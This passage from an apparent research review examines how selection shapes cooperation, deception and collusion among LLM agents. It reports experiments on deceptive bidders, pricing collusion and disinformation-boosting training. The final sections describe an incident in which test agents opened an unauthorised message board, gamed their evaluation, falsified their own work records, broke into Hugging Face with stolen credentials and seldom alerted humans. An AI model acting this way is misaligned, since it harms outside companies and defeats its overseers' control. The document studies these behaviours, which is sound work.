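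Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns those who help bad recipients. Stern judging fails when individuals keep their own records, so the model could work well as a marketplace's sole judge but badly if each company ran its own copy, because copies with different experiences would form different opinions. The models' verdicts also shifted somewhat with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names, and more strongly with the setting. Even copies that observed the same event might therefore disagree if they described it differently.

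Pires and colleagues also tried to steer the judgements with extra instructions. When told that their verdicts could influence others and that the aim was to maximise cooperation, the models tested moved towards image scoring. That would help where opinions are private, but with a shared record it would produce less cooperation than simple standing, despite the stated aim.

### How agents can use mediators and contracts

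Reputation gives agents a reason to cooperate by affecting how later partners treat them, whereas mediators and contracts change the incentives within a single game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared both approaches with simple repetition. They told each agent to maximise its own points and tested four dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In a three-player public goods game, each player could contribute 1 unit, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally.
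- In a trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers chose prices from 2 to 5. Equal prices earned each seller that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2, and the dearer one earned the lower price minus 2.

A mediator is a third party with a published rule. Each agent can play for itself or delegate its move to the mediator, which acts according to how many agents have delegated. Suppose the mediator in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects on behalf of the delegating agent if only one does. Each agent's payoffs are as follows:

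| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates alone | Partner defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more when the partner also delegates. If a share x of the population delegates and the rest defect, delegators average 1 + x while defectors earn 1. Delegators therefore spread from any starting share, whereas tit-for-tat needs a starting share of a quarter when agents play five rounds on average. But delegators have only a very small advantage while they are rare, because they earn more than defectors only when they meet each other.

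A contract transfers payoff between agents based on their actions, without adding to the total. For example, two agents could agree that whoever defects gives the other 1.5 units of payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 1.5 | 1 |

An agent now earns 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does, whereas before it earned 1 less. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because it exceeds what an agent saves by defecting. Under such a contract, neither agent needs to trust the other, though both must trust whoever collects the payment.

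In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, each agent proposed the rules for a mediator or contract, and all agents then voted for every proposal they found acceptable. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to opt in, by delegating to the winning mediator or accepting the winning contract, and the agents played the game once.

The models were reasonably good at proposing mediators and contracts. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, meaning that no agent could gain by being the only one not to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's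 approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Weak proposals did little damage because a group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members vote for it.

### Six models before and after selection

In the repetition tests, Tewolde and colleagues gave the game a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round and showed agents the last three rounds. The reputation tests used the same settings but gave each agent a new partner every round. One version showed agents only their partner's recent actions, and another also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

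The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The agents played in every combination, and the researchers used the results to simulate users who switch to models that earn more. All six started with equal shares, which changed over 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The table shows the average payoff across the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

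| Mechanism | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own actions | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' actions | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made outcomes slightly worse without a mechanism and much better with repetition, a mediator or a contract. GPT-4o's results help to explain why. Without a mechanism, it cooperated about half the time in most of the games while the newer models almost always defected, so selection removed it for being too cooperative. With mediators, selection removed it because it cooperated too little, often failing to delegate even when that was clearly to its advantage. It earned 0.24 with mediators, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning.

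Before selection, contracts outperformed mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator but had less trouble following a contract. The difference disappeared once those two models had lost most of their share of the population. Selection improved results most under repetition. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the opening round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, and mixed groups recovered poorly from these early defections.

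Selection here only changed the shares of six fixed models, so no new exploiter could enter and no agent could adapt to the survivors' weaknesses. A score close to 1 therefore shows that the surviving models cooperate with one another, but not that they could withstand an agent built to exploit them. Each combination of models also played only three times, so a model may have won a particular simulation partly by luck. The averages across games and models are more reliable than any single result.

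Under contracts, an agent skilled at drafting one-sided terms and getting them approved might exploit others without ever breaking a contract. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on average before selection, more than an agent gets when everyone cooperates. It could earn that much only at the expense of others, and Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, earned just 0.56.

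The traveller's dilemma also shows that a high score can be bad for people outside the game. Full cooperation means that both sellers charge the highest possible price, and the payoffs don't count the effect on customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Contracts seem especially suited to collusion, because rival pricing agents could agree that whichever one cuts its price must compensate the other.

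### Why a record of past actions did less

Reputation performed poorly because the models punished defectors but did not reward cooperators. They defected against agents that had defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. This undermines the main reason to build a record of cooperation.

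Agents cooperated slightly less when they saw the fuller history, and less still when it covered more past rounds, although it should have helped them tell cheating from justified refusal. Vallinder and Hughes had found the opposite with older models. In their donor game, shortening the chain of past donations from three steps to one weakened cooperation among Claude agents and eliminated it among Gemini agents. Perhaps a single chain of donations is easier to interpret than a branching record of who did what to whom.

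It is also unclear why gossip worked so much better for Zhu and colleagues. Their agents gave more weight to the future, with each round counting 99 per cent as much as the one before. They received a written judgement along with each action, and the prompt reminded donors that everyone could read it. In Tewolde and colleagues' reputation tests, agents had to judge a mixed group of strangers from their actions alone. The poor result with 0s and 1s suggests that the written judgement matters, but nobody has varied these conditions one at a time in the same game.

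Tewolde and colleagues also did not test reputation under selection. Replicator dynamics requires the payoff to each model against each combination of others, and they could not construct a sensible version of these payoffs for games in which partners changed every round. Selection might have improved cooperation by removing the models that defected first, as it did with repetition, or it might have favoured those models, since cooperators got so little in return.

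### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent may also cooperate out of habit, whether or not it benefits. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. Players keep whatever they have left if the pool reaches 120 units; otherwise, they lose it all with probability p.

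If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40(1 − p). The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and by contributing just enough to reach the target when p is above it. For example, contributing nothing leaves each player with an average of 36 units at a 10 per cent risk, but only 4 at a 90 per cent risk.

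When all six players ran on the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent and none did when it was 10 per cent. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing 20 units to avoid a small chance of losing everything, but not contributing when there is no risk, which four of the five models also did.

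The researchers then replaced the prompt's moral wording, including "climate account" and "disaster", with neutral terms. The agents' behaviour changed little until the researchers also told them that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
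| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing if there was no risk, but they still treated a 10 per cent risk like a 90 per cent one. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly raised its contributions with the risk, from low amounts at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

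When Huynh and colleagues separately asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna whether contributing or keeping the money paid more on average, the models usually answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. This mismatch weakens any conclusion drawn from models' accounts of their own choices, including the finding by Tewolde and colleagues that agents mostly justified their moves by self-interest.

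The models responded to their partners, but only in simple ways. When grouped with five scripted players who always contributed 4, GPT-5.6 Luna gave little, and Gemini stopped once the pool reached its target. Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the target was reached. Poor arithmetic could explain some of this, because the prompt did not show the running total and the agents had to add it up themselves. The models played 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best choice was the equal share they usually contributed anyway.

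High cooperation in a single setting is therefore weak evidence of why an agent cooperates. A better test is to make cooperation unprofitable and see whether it stops. The older donor experiment did not include this test. Cooperation among its Claude agents grew whether a gift was multiplied by 1.5, 2 or 3, which could reflect either a response to incentives or a generous default.

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence, since their reasoning models helped when gossip made helping worthwhile and stopped when the game had a known end. Tewolde and colleagues offer a useful comparison, because the same models defected without a mechanism and cooperated with one. In that study, however, cooperation under reputation tended to rise when the researchers lowered the chance of another round, whereas theory predicts a fall because agents have less reason to protect their record.

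The prompts in both of those experiments included an instruction to maximise the agent's own payoff, while the original prompt in the collective-risk game included no goal. Ordinary instructions to an AI agent probably fall between the two. An agent that shares costs fairly by default might stop doing so once its owner adds a sentence about maximising profit, and users who copy successful prompts could spread that sentence quickly.

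### Selection in a population of six or thirty

Huynh and colleagues also simulated users who copy higher-earning models, using the pairwise imitation rule with β = 1. They kept the group size at six and varied the population size. When the population consisted of a single group, selection favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than its partners, at every risk level they tried. At 90 per cent risk, the selected groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. With a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 per cent.

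For example, Qwen often contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If one Qwen agent does this in a group with five Gemini agents, who contribute 20 each, the pool ends at 118 and misses its target. At a 90 per cent risk, withholding the last 2 units reduces Qwen's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, but this is still slightly more than each Gemini agent's expected payoff of 2.

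In a population of six, all five Gemini agents suffer this loss, so Qwen comes out ahead. With seven agents, one Gemini agent at a time can avoid playing with Qwen. Each Gemini agent then has a one-in-six chance of being in a successful group and averages a payoff of 5. With 30 agents, it rarely meets Qwen and averages 16.9. The models of harming a rival show the same effect. In the full simulation, which used payoffs from the actual games, Gemini overtook Qwen at seven or eight agents.

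A large population differs from a large group. The groups here stay small while the population grows, so a model that ruins its own group falls behind models in groups that succeed. In the experiments with written strategies, by contrast, groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish. Huynh and colleagues found that weak selection or the removal of one model could change which model won. At a 10 per cent risk, Qwen won in both populations, but at that risk the group would have done best if nobody had contributed.

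## Experiments in which competition selects for deception, low quality or collusion

Selection spreads traits that earn more, along with any other traits the high earners happen to share. The people who set the payment rule may not be watching those other traits. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues, October 2026) demonstrates this in a very simple market.

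### A market that charges by the word

Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. They had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

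In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model the payment rule, and the agents had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not have planned how to make a profit.

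The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round under either rule. By the last round, agents in the accuracy market were making about 70 units a round, while agents in the token market were still losing 60, because only answers shorter than 100 tokens made a profit. An average of two agents went bankrupt in the token market each round, and in eight of its ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founding prompt. Prompts from late in the runs included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

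The last row is a control. The researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents, so prompts varied and were inherited, but earnings did not affect which agents were removed or copied. Accuracy still rose to 67 per cent. The rise is not statistically significant after correcting for the twelve tests in the paper (p = 0.12), but it may be real. A model that rewrites a prompt could tend to add instructions that happen to improve arithmetic, such as working step by step.

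Up to half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market could therefore have come from the rewriting, though accuracy still ended significantly higher than in the control. In the token market, selection probably lowered accuracy by more than the fall from 37 to 10 per cent, since accuracy might have risen without it. Token use in the accuracy market did not rise significantly more than in the control, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the rise to selection.

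### Correlated traits

Biologists call two traits correlated if they tend to vary together, so that selection on one also changes the other. Here the traits were accuracy and length. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it could only work through a long multiplication by writing out the steps. An instruction to be silent therefore prevented most of the calculation. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, and it was nearly as high in the control, so selection did not create the link.

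Suppose half the prompts require full working and produce correct answers 80 per cent of the time, while the other half require silence and produce them 10 per cent of the time. If tokens are expensive, the prompts requiring silence might be copied three times as often as the others. Average accuracy would then fall from 45 to 27.5 per cent in one generation, although accuracy is not part of the payment rule.

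The obvious remedy is to fine agents for errors as well as charging them for tokens, but the fine has to be large enough. In the last round, agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. At a charge of one unit per token, the accuracy-market agents would earn more only if the fine exceeded 283/0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units, customers would have to catch about two thirds of the errors. Catching that many is easy in arithmetic but much harder in, say, summaries of long contracts.

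The experiment is good evidence that selection can reshape a population of prompts without any agent intending it. The paper likens the resulting agents, which were cheap to run and mostly wrong, to selfish ones in Hendrycks's wide sense. But the experiment didn't test how agents treat each other, because they never traded, exchanged messages or otherwise interacted, and no agent's answer affected another's pay. The researchers also used only one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings after a pilot, so the result shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often it would.

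### Models trained to win an audience

Training can produce a similar side effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for every product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

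The table gives the results of the second method. GPT-4o judged which messages were harmful, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
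| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou summarise the sales result as 6.3 per cent more sales with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. The absolute changes are also small. Across pitches for 1,024 test products, the 14 per cent rise amounts to three or four extra misleading pitches. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much larger, from about 17 posts to 49. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often, even though they were instructed to remain truthful.

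Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate after training. The link between popularity and falsehood thus seems to depend on the model as well as the incentive, so a developer would have to measure it for each model. In sales, at least, people also preferred the trained Llama's descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so their greater appeal was not just a quirk of the simulated audience.

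Training here favoured some of a model's own messages over others. This is selection among actions rather than agents, because no agent replaced another. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would also help, because comparison with the untrained model cannot separate the effect of pleasing an audience from the effect of further training in general.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

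In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timetable, and a client chose between them based only on their public statements. An auditor with access to the profiles counted the false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. After a session, an agent read the transcript, reflected on it, and rewrote its own instructions.

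The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no mention of deception in the prompt, the six-model averages changed as follows.

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The agents were therefore deceptive before any revision. Deception then increased moderately, while wins increased sixfold, so much of the improvement may have come from other improvements in bidding. When told to favour honesty in revising its instructions, Gemini won every contest. The auditor still counted more than five false claims per session, which suggests that the guidance did not make it honest.

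Deceptive strategies carried over to new scenarios better than honest ones. The researchers tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. Qwen won all nine after revising its instructions when the stated aim was deception, and six when it was honesty.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace. Their experiment does not test this, because each agent revised its instructions only once, after a single session, and nobody copied the winners or removed the losers. Testing stability would require introducing a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and seeing whether honesty spreads. Clients would also need to be able to learn that a bidder had lied, since a firm that wins a contract with false claims usually has to deliver something afterwards.

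### When cooperation means keeping prices high

Deceptive bidders harm the client by competing too hard, but sellers can also harm customers by cooperating with each other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied this in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 unit to make. If a firm raises its price, some customers switch to the other firm and some buy nothing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), which repeated part of the study, calculates two reference prices for this market. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price while the other firm's stays the same, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is about 1.93.

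The same demand formula gives a firm's profit per period for each combination of these prices.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 34 | 12 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 34, 22 and 12 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating means charging the high price. When both firms do so, together they gain about 23 units more than under competitive pricing, while customers lose about 39, partly by paying more and partly by going without.

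Everything that helps cooperators survive in the standard game therefore helps high prices survive here. Suppose some agents start by charging 1.93 and then match the rival's last price, while the rest always charge 1.47. If the same two agents meet for five periods on average, the price-matching agents spread once they make up about a fifth of the population, compared with a quarter for tit-for-tat with the standard payoffs. If agents meet only once, high prices die out, just as cooperation did in the one-shot game, and customers benefit.

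### How language models set prices

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to avoid competition or that the rival was a computer program. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, using two versions of the instructions. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales.

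Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first, and total profits came close to monopoly profits. When the researchers asked, agents with the first version also answered correctly that lower prices increase sales, so a lack of this knowledge doesn't explain the difference. In the paper's August 2026 version, Fish and colleagues report that prices also exceed the competitive level with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

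To find out why, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally. This shows, more reliably than the notes alone, that avoiding a price war is part of the reason. It is unclear where in their training the models learned to do this.

Actual retaliation seems to have been mild. With the first version of the instructions, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by an average of about 1 cent in the next period. Unless that average includes a few severe punishments, this would hardly deter a firm from undercutting. The agents may have kept prices high mainly because they expected retaliation and rarely tested that expectation.

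Garra found a weaker version of the effect with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the wording about profitability and in 29 per cent with the wording about undercutting. Even with the profitability wording, they exceeded the monopoly level in only about 5 per cent of runs. Agents given the undercutting wording responded more strongly to a rival's last price, the opposite of what Fish and colleagues had found, so high prices and strong retaliation evidently need not go together.

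Neither study applied selection to pricing agents. Firms earn more when both use the first wording, but this does not establish that firms would adopt it, because a firm charging 1.93 earns only 12 against a rival that undercuts it (see the table above). To predict which wording would spread, researchers would also need the profits when the two firms use different wordings.

### One prompt for both sellers

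*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) comes closer to selection by using a language model as an optimiser to improve the sellers' instructions. Two GPT-5.2 agents sold rival products in four simulated markets. After each round, the optimiser read the records and rewrote the single prompt that both agents used, aiming to raise their combined profit. Tian barred it from recommending specific prices or putting secret messages in the prompt.

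Over three rounds of rewriting the prompt, the optimiser added advice to follow a rival's price upwards while keeping a steady discount, and to avoid charging the same price. The agents' prices became more stable, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03 for the last round). The new prompt also worked in four markets that the optimiser had not seen. However, prices had been above the competitive level from the start, and total profit did not rise significantly.

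This change came from an outside optimiser revising one shared prompt, and no agents competed to survive. The set-up favours collusion because both players inherit the same instructions and the optimiser judges those instructions by the pair's total, so undercutting gains nothing. A shared reward network favoured river-cleaning in the Cleanup game for the same reason. Independent rivals would not normally arrange this, but a software supplier serving several competing shops could do so by accident if it kept whichever prompt raised its clients' average profit.

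### Making high prices less profitable

Garra also tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents, running each combination of remedy and wording seven times. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from a firm's profits, and the deductions grew the longer and further prices stayed above the competitive level. The third added another seller that picked random prices around 1.47. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

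| Remedy | Wording about profitability | Wording about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The third seller had the largest effect, even though Garra recalculated the competitive price to account for it. But a regulator can hardly create a new competitor in every market, and prices well below the competitive level are not necessarily a good target.

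Damages worked almost perfectly, and the agents did not need to know the rule because they could see that their profits were lower. In the example above, each firm gains about 11.5 units per period from the high price. An authority that detected high prices in one period out of ten would therefore have to charge each firm more than 115 units each time it detected them. It would also have to know the competitive price. Garra could calculate this from the demand formula, but a real authority would have to estimate it from data that the firms largely control.

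## What deployed AI agents show about selection and cooperation

In the experiments, researchers set the payoffs and could see which agents spread. Outside the laboratory, investigators have to reconstruct both from records that companies control. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an unusually well-documented case. The attacking agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests rather than working for customers, but they broke into real systems.

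### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

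About 1,200 agents found each other through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the models ran with reduced safeguards.

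The agents on the board were not a random sample of those launched. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents given these unsolved tasks looked for a way round them and found the board.

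Before the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to cheat the test, although some agents helped each other look for proper solutions. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another whose budget was running out. It divided the work into projects and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all assignments. Agents also claimed ownership of shared files and gave each other time to veto risky steps, though one allowed only about 40 seconds. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. METR found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

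On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online. Agents broke into the company's systems the next day, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon took part, so most of the roughly 500 board users who never joined probably did not choose to stay out. Many may have finished before the attack began. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

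METR concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They already knew how to generate answers, but expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly looking for information about the scorer and about 30 for solutions or other agents' records, though METR says these motives were often hard to separate. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents wanted the test's answers, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for solutions online.

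As METR understands it, OpenAI's scoring did not include the check the agents assumed, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

### What the agents gave up for each other

Agents gave up little by joining the attack, since each could hope to use whatever the group found. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group.

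Stronger evidence of cooperation comes from experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. Recruiters approached agents near the end of their budgets and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. Many volunteers, however, thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then decided that its prospects were perhaps near zero and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had invented one of these experiments, cancelled its attempt minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

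Suppose an experiment raises the chance of success by one percentage point for each of 100 other agents, a total gain of one expected success. A volunteer with a 5 per cent chance of success gives up 0.05 expected successes, and one with a 90 per cent chance gives up 0.9. An agent that valued others' success a tenth as much as its own would volunteer in the first case but not the second. The sacrifices on the board may therefore reflect only weak concern for other agents.

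Reciprocity explains little of the agents' help for each other. METR saw only a few explicit trades, such as two agents each offering to guard the other's files, and noticed no free-riding. Most agents shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. Since nearly all were copies of one model facing similar problems, they may have treated each other as teammates.

### Objections and warnings

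METR describes one agent that refused to take part after recognising another's activity as malicious. A second agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset for access, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). Agents could restrain each other, but they rarely did so to stop the attack itself. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead, and one reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

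A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some thought it was not their job, some saw no way to do it, and others posted on the message board instead. Any scheme that relies on agents to report their peers would have to overcome this reluctance.

These counts are uncertain. METR searched the full set twelve times but never specifically for refusals, so there may have been more of them. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

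### How training and withdrawal pulled in opposite directions

OpenAI's report contains some evidence of selection during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and wrote their own. The research model behind most of the attack trained while this channel was open. OpenAI later found from its records that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

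OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of legitimate training in which models work together through an official tool. That could explain why agents learned to give help as well as take it. If training scores each agent only on its own task, an agent that reads a useful note does better, so training reinforces reading notes. The agent that wrote the note gains only if another agent replies with something useful. OpenAI gives the example of a message that offers one answer and asks for another. Training could reinforce such an exchange even if the agents had no concern for others. Scoring the whole team would more directly reward giving help, as it did in the river-cleaning game.

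On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared service and erased everything on it. By the end of 8 July, agents in new tests had created two message boards, and the agents that created the second did not know about the first. The behaviour therefore did not depend on old messages. Either the model had learned the habit in training, or impossible tasks and a shared service are enough to prompt it in any capable model. METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents, which fits both explanations.

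By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The domestication argument relies on this kind of removal, but here it came 72 days after the first note. An internal team had noticed activity on a message board around 26 May, and staff responding to a security alert on 27 June had decided that the test did not need to stop. During part of that time, training was reinforcing behaviour that OpenAI later tried to remove.

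OpenAI withdrew a model whose copies had worked together very effectively, because they had harmed outsiders and breached OpenAI's own security. The withdrawal did not reward cooperation between agents. OpenAI plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels and to treat unauthorised coordination as a reason to escalate. It also trains models to work together through its official tool. Together, these measures could favour agents that cooperate only with partners their developer has approved. Such agents would not necessarily treat another company's agents fairly.

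Withdrawing a model may not remove all of its influence, since it may already have generated training data for other models. METR's investigation did not cover whether the research model had influenced products in this or other indirect ways.

### Copying, switching and ratings

Agents on the message board also copied each other's methods. The first personal mailbox, created on 9 July, never received a message. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the board's main list had become too long, and other agents used its mailbox. Later still, another agent inspected a mailbox and copied the arrangement. Methods for falsifying parts of an agent's own work record also spread, eventually appearing in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. At least three agents had apparently found such methods earlier, but the version that spread included ready-to-use code.

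Behaviour on the board therefore varied, agents copied it, and some versions spread further than others. The agents copied what was easy to use and visibly worked. This differed somewhat from the payoff-biased imitation in the simulations, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer and the others could not see its final score.

The incident reports do not document users switching agents, companies copying rivals' prompts, or marketplaces promoting highly rated agents. Willis and colleagues describe their simulation of users copying one another as structural rather than predictive. It shows where such copying would lead, but not whether real users do it or how fast.

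In a marketplace with ratings, the effect on cooperation would depend on who rates the agents. An assistant that overbooks restaurants might get top marks from every user. If restaurants could also rate it, selection could start to work against overbooking.

### Crawlers and an overloaded service

Competing agents can also exhaust a resource they share. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers, which download web pages for training language models, put so much load on small code-hosting sites that some went down. Each crawler's operator gains by collecting data faster, but if a site goes down, no crawler can collect from it and its ordinary users lose access.

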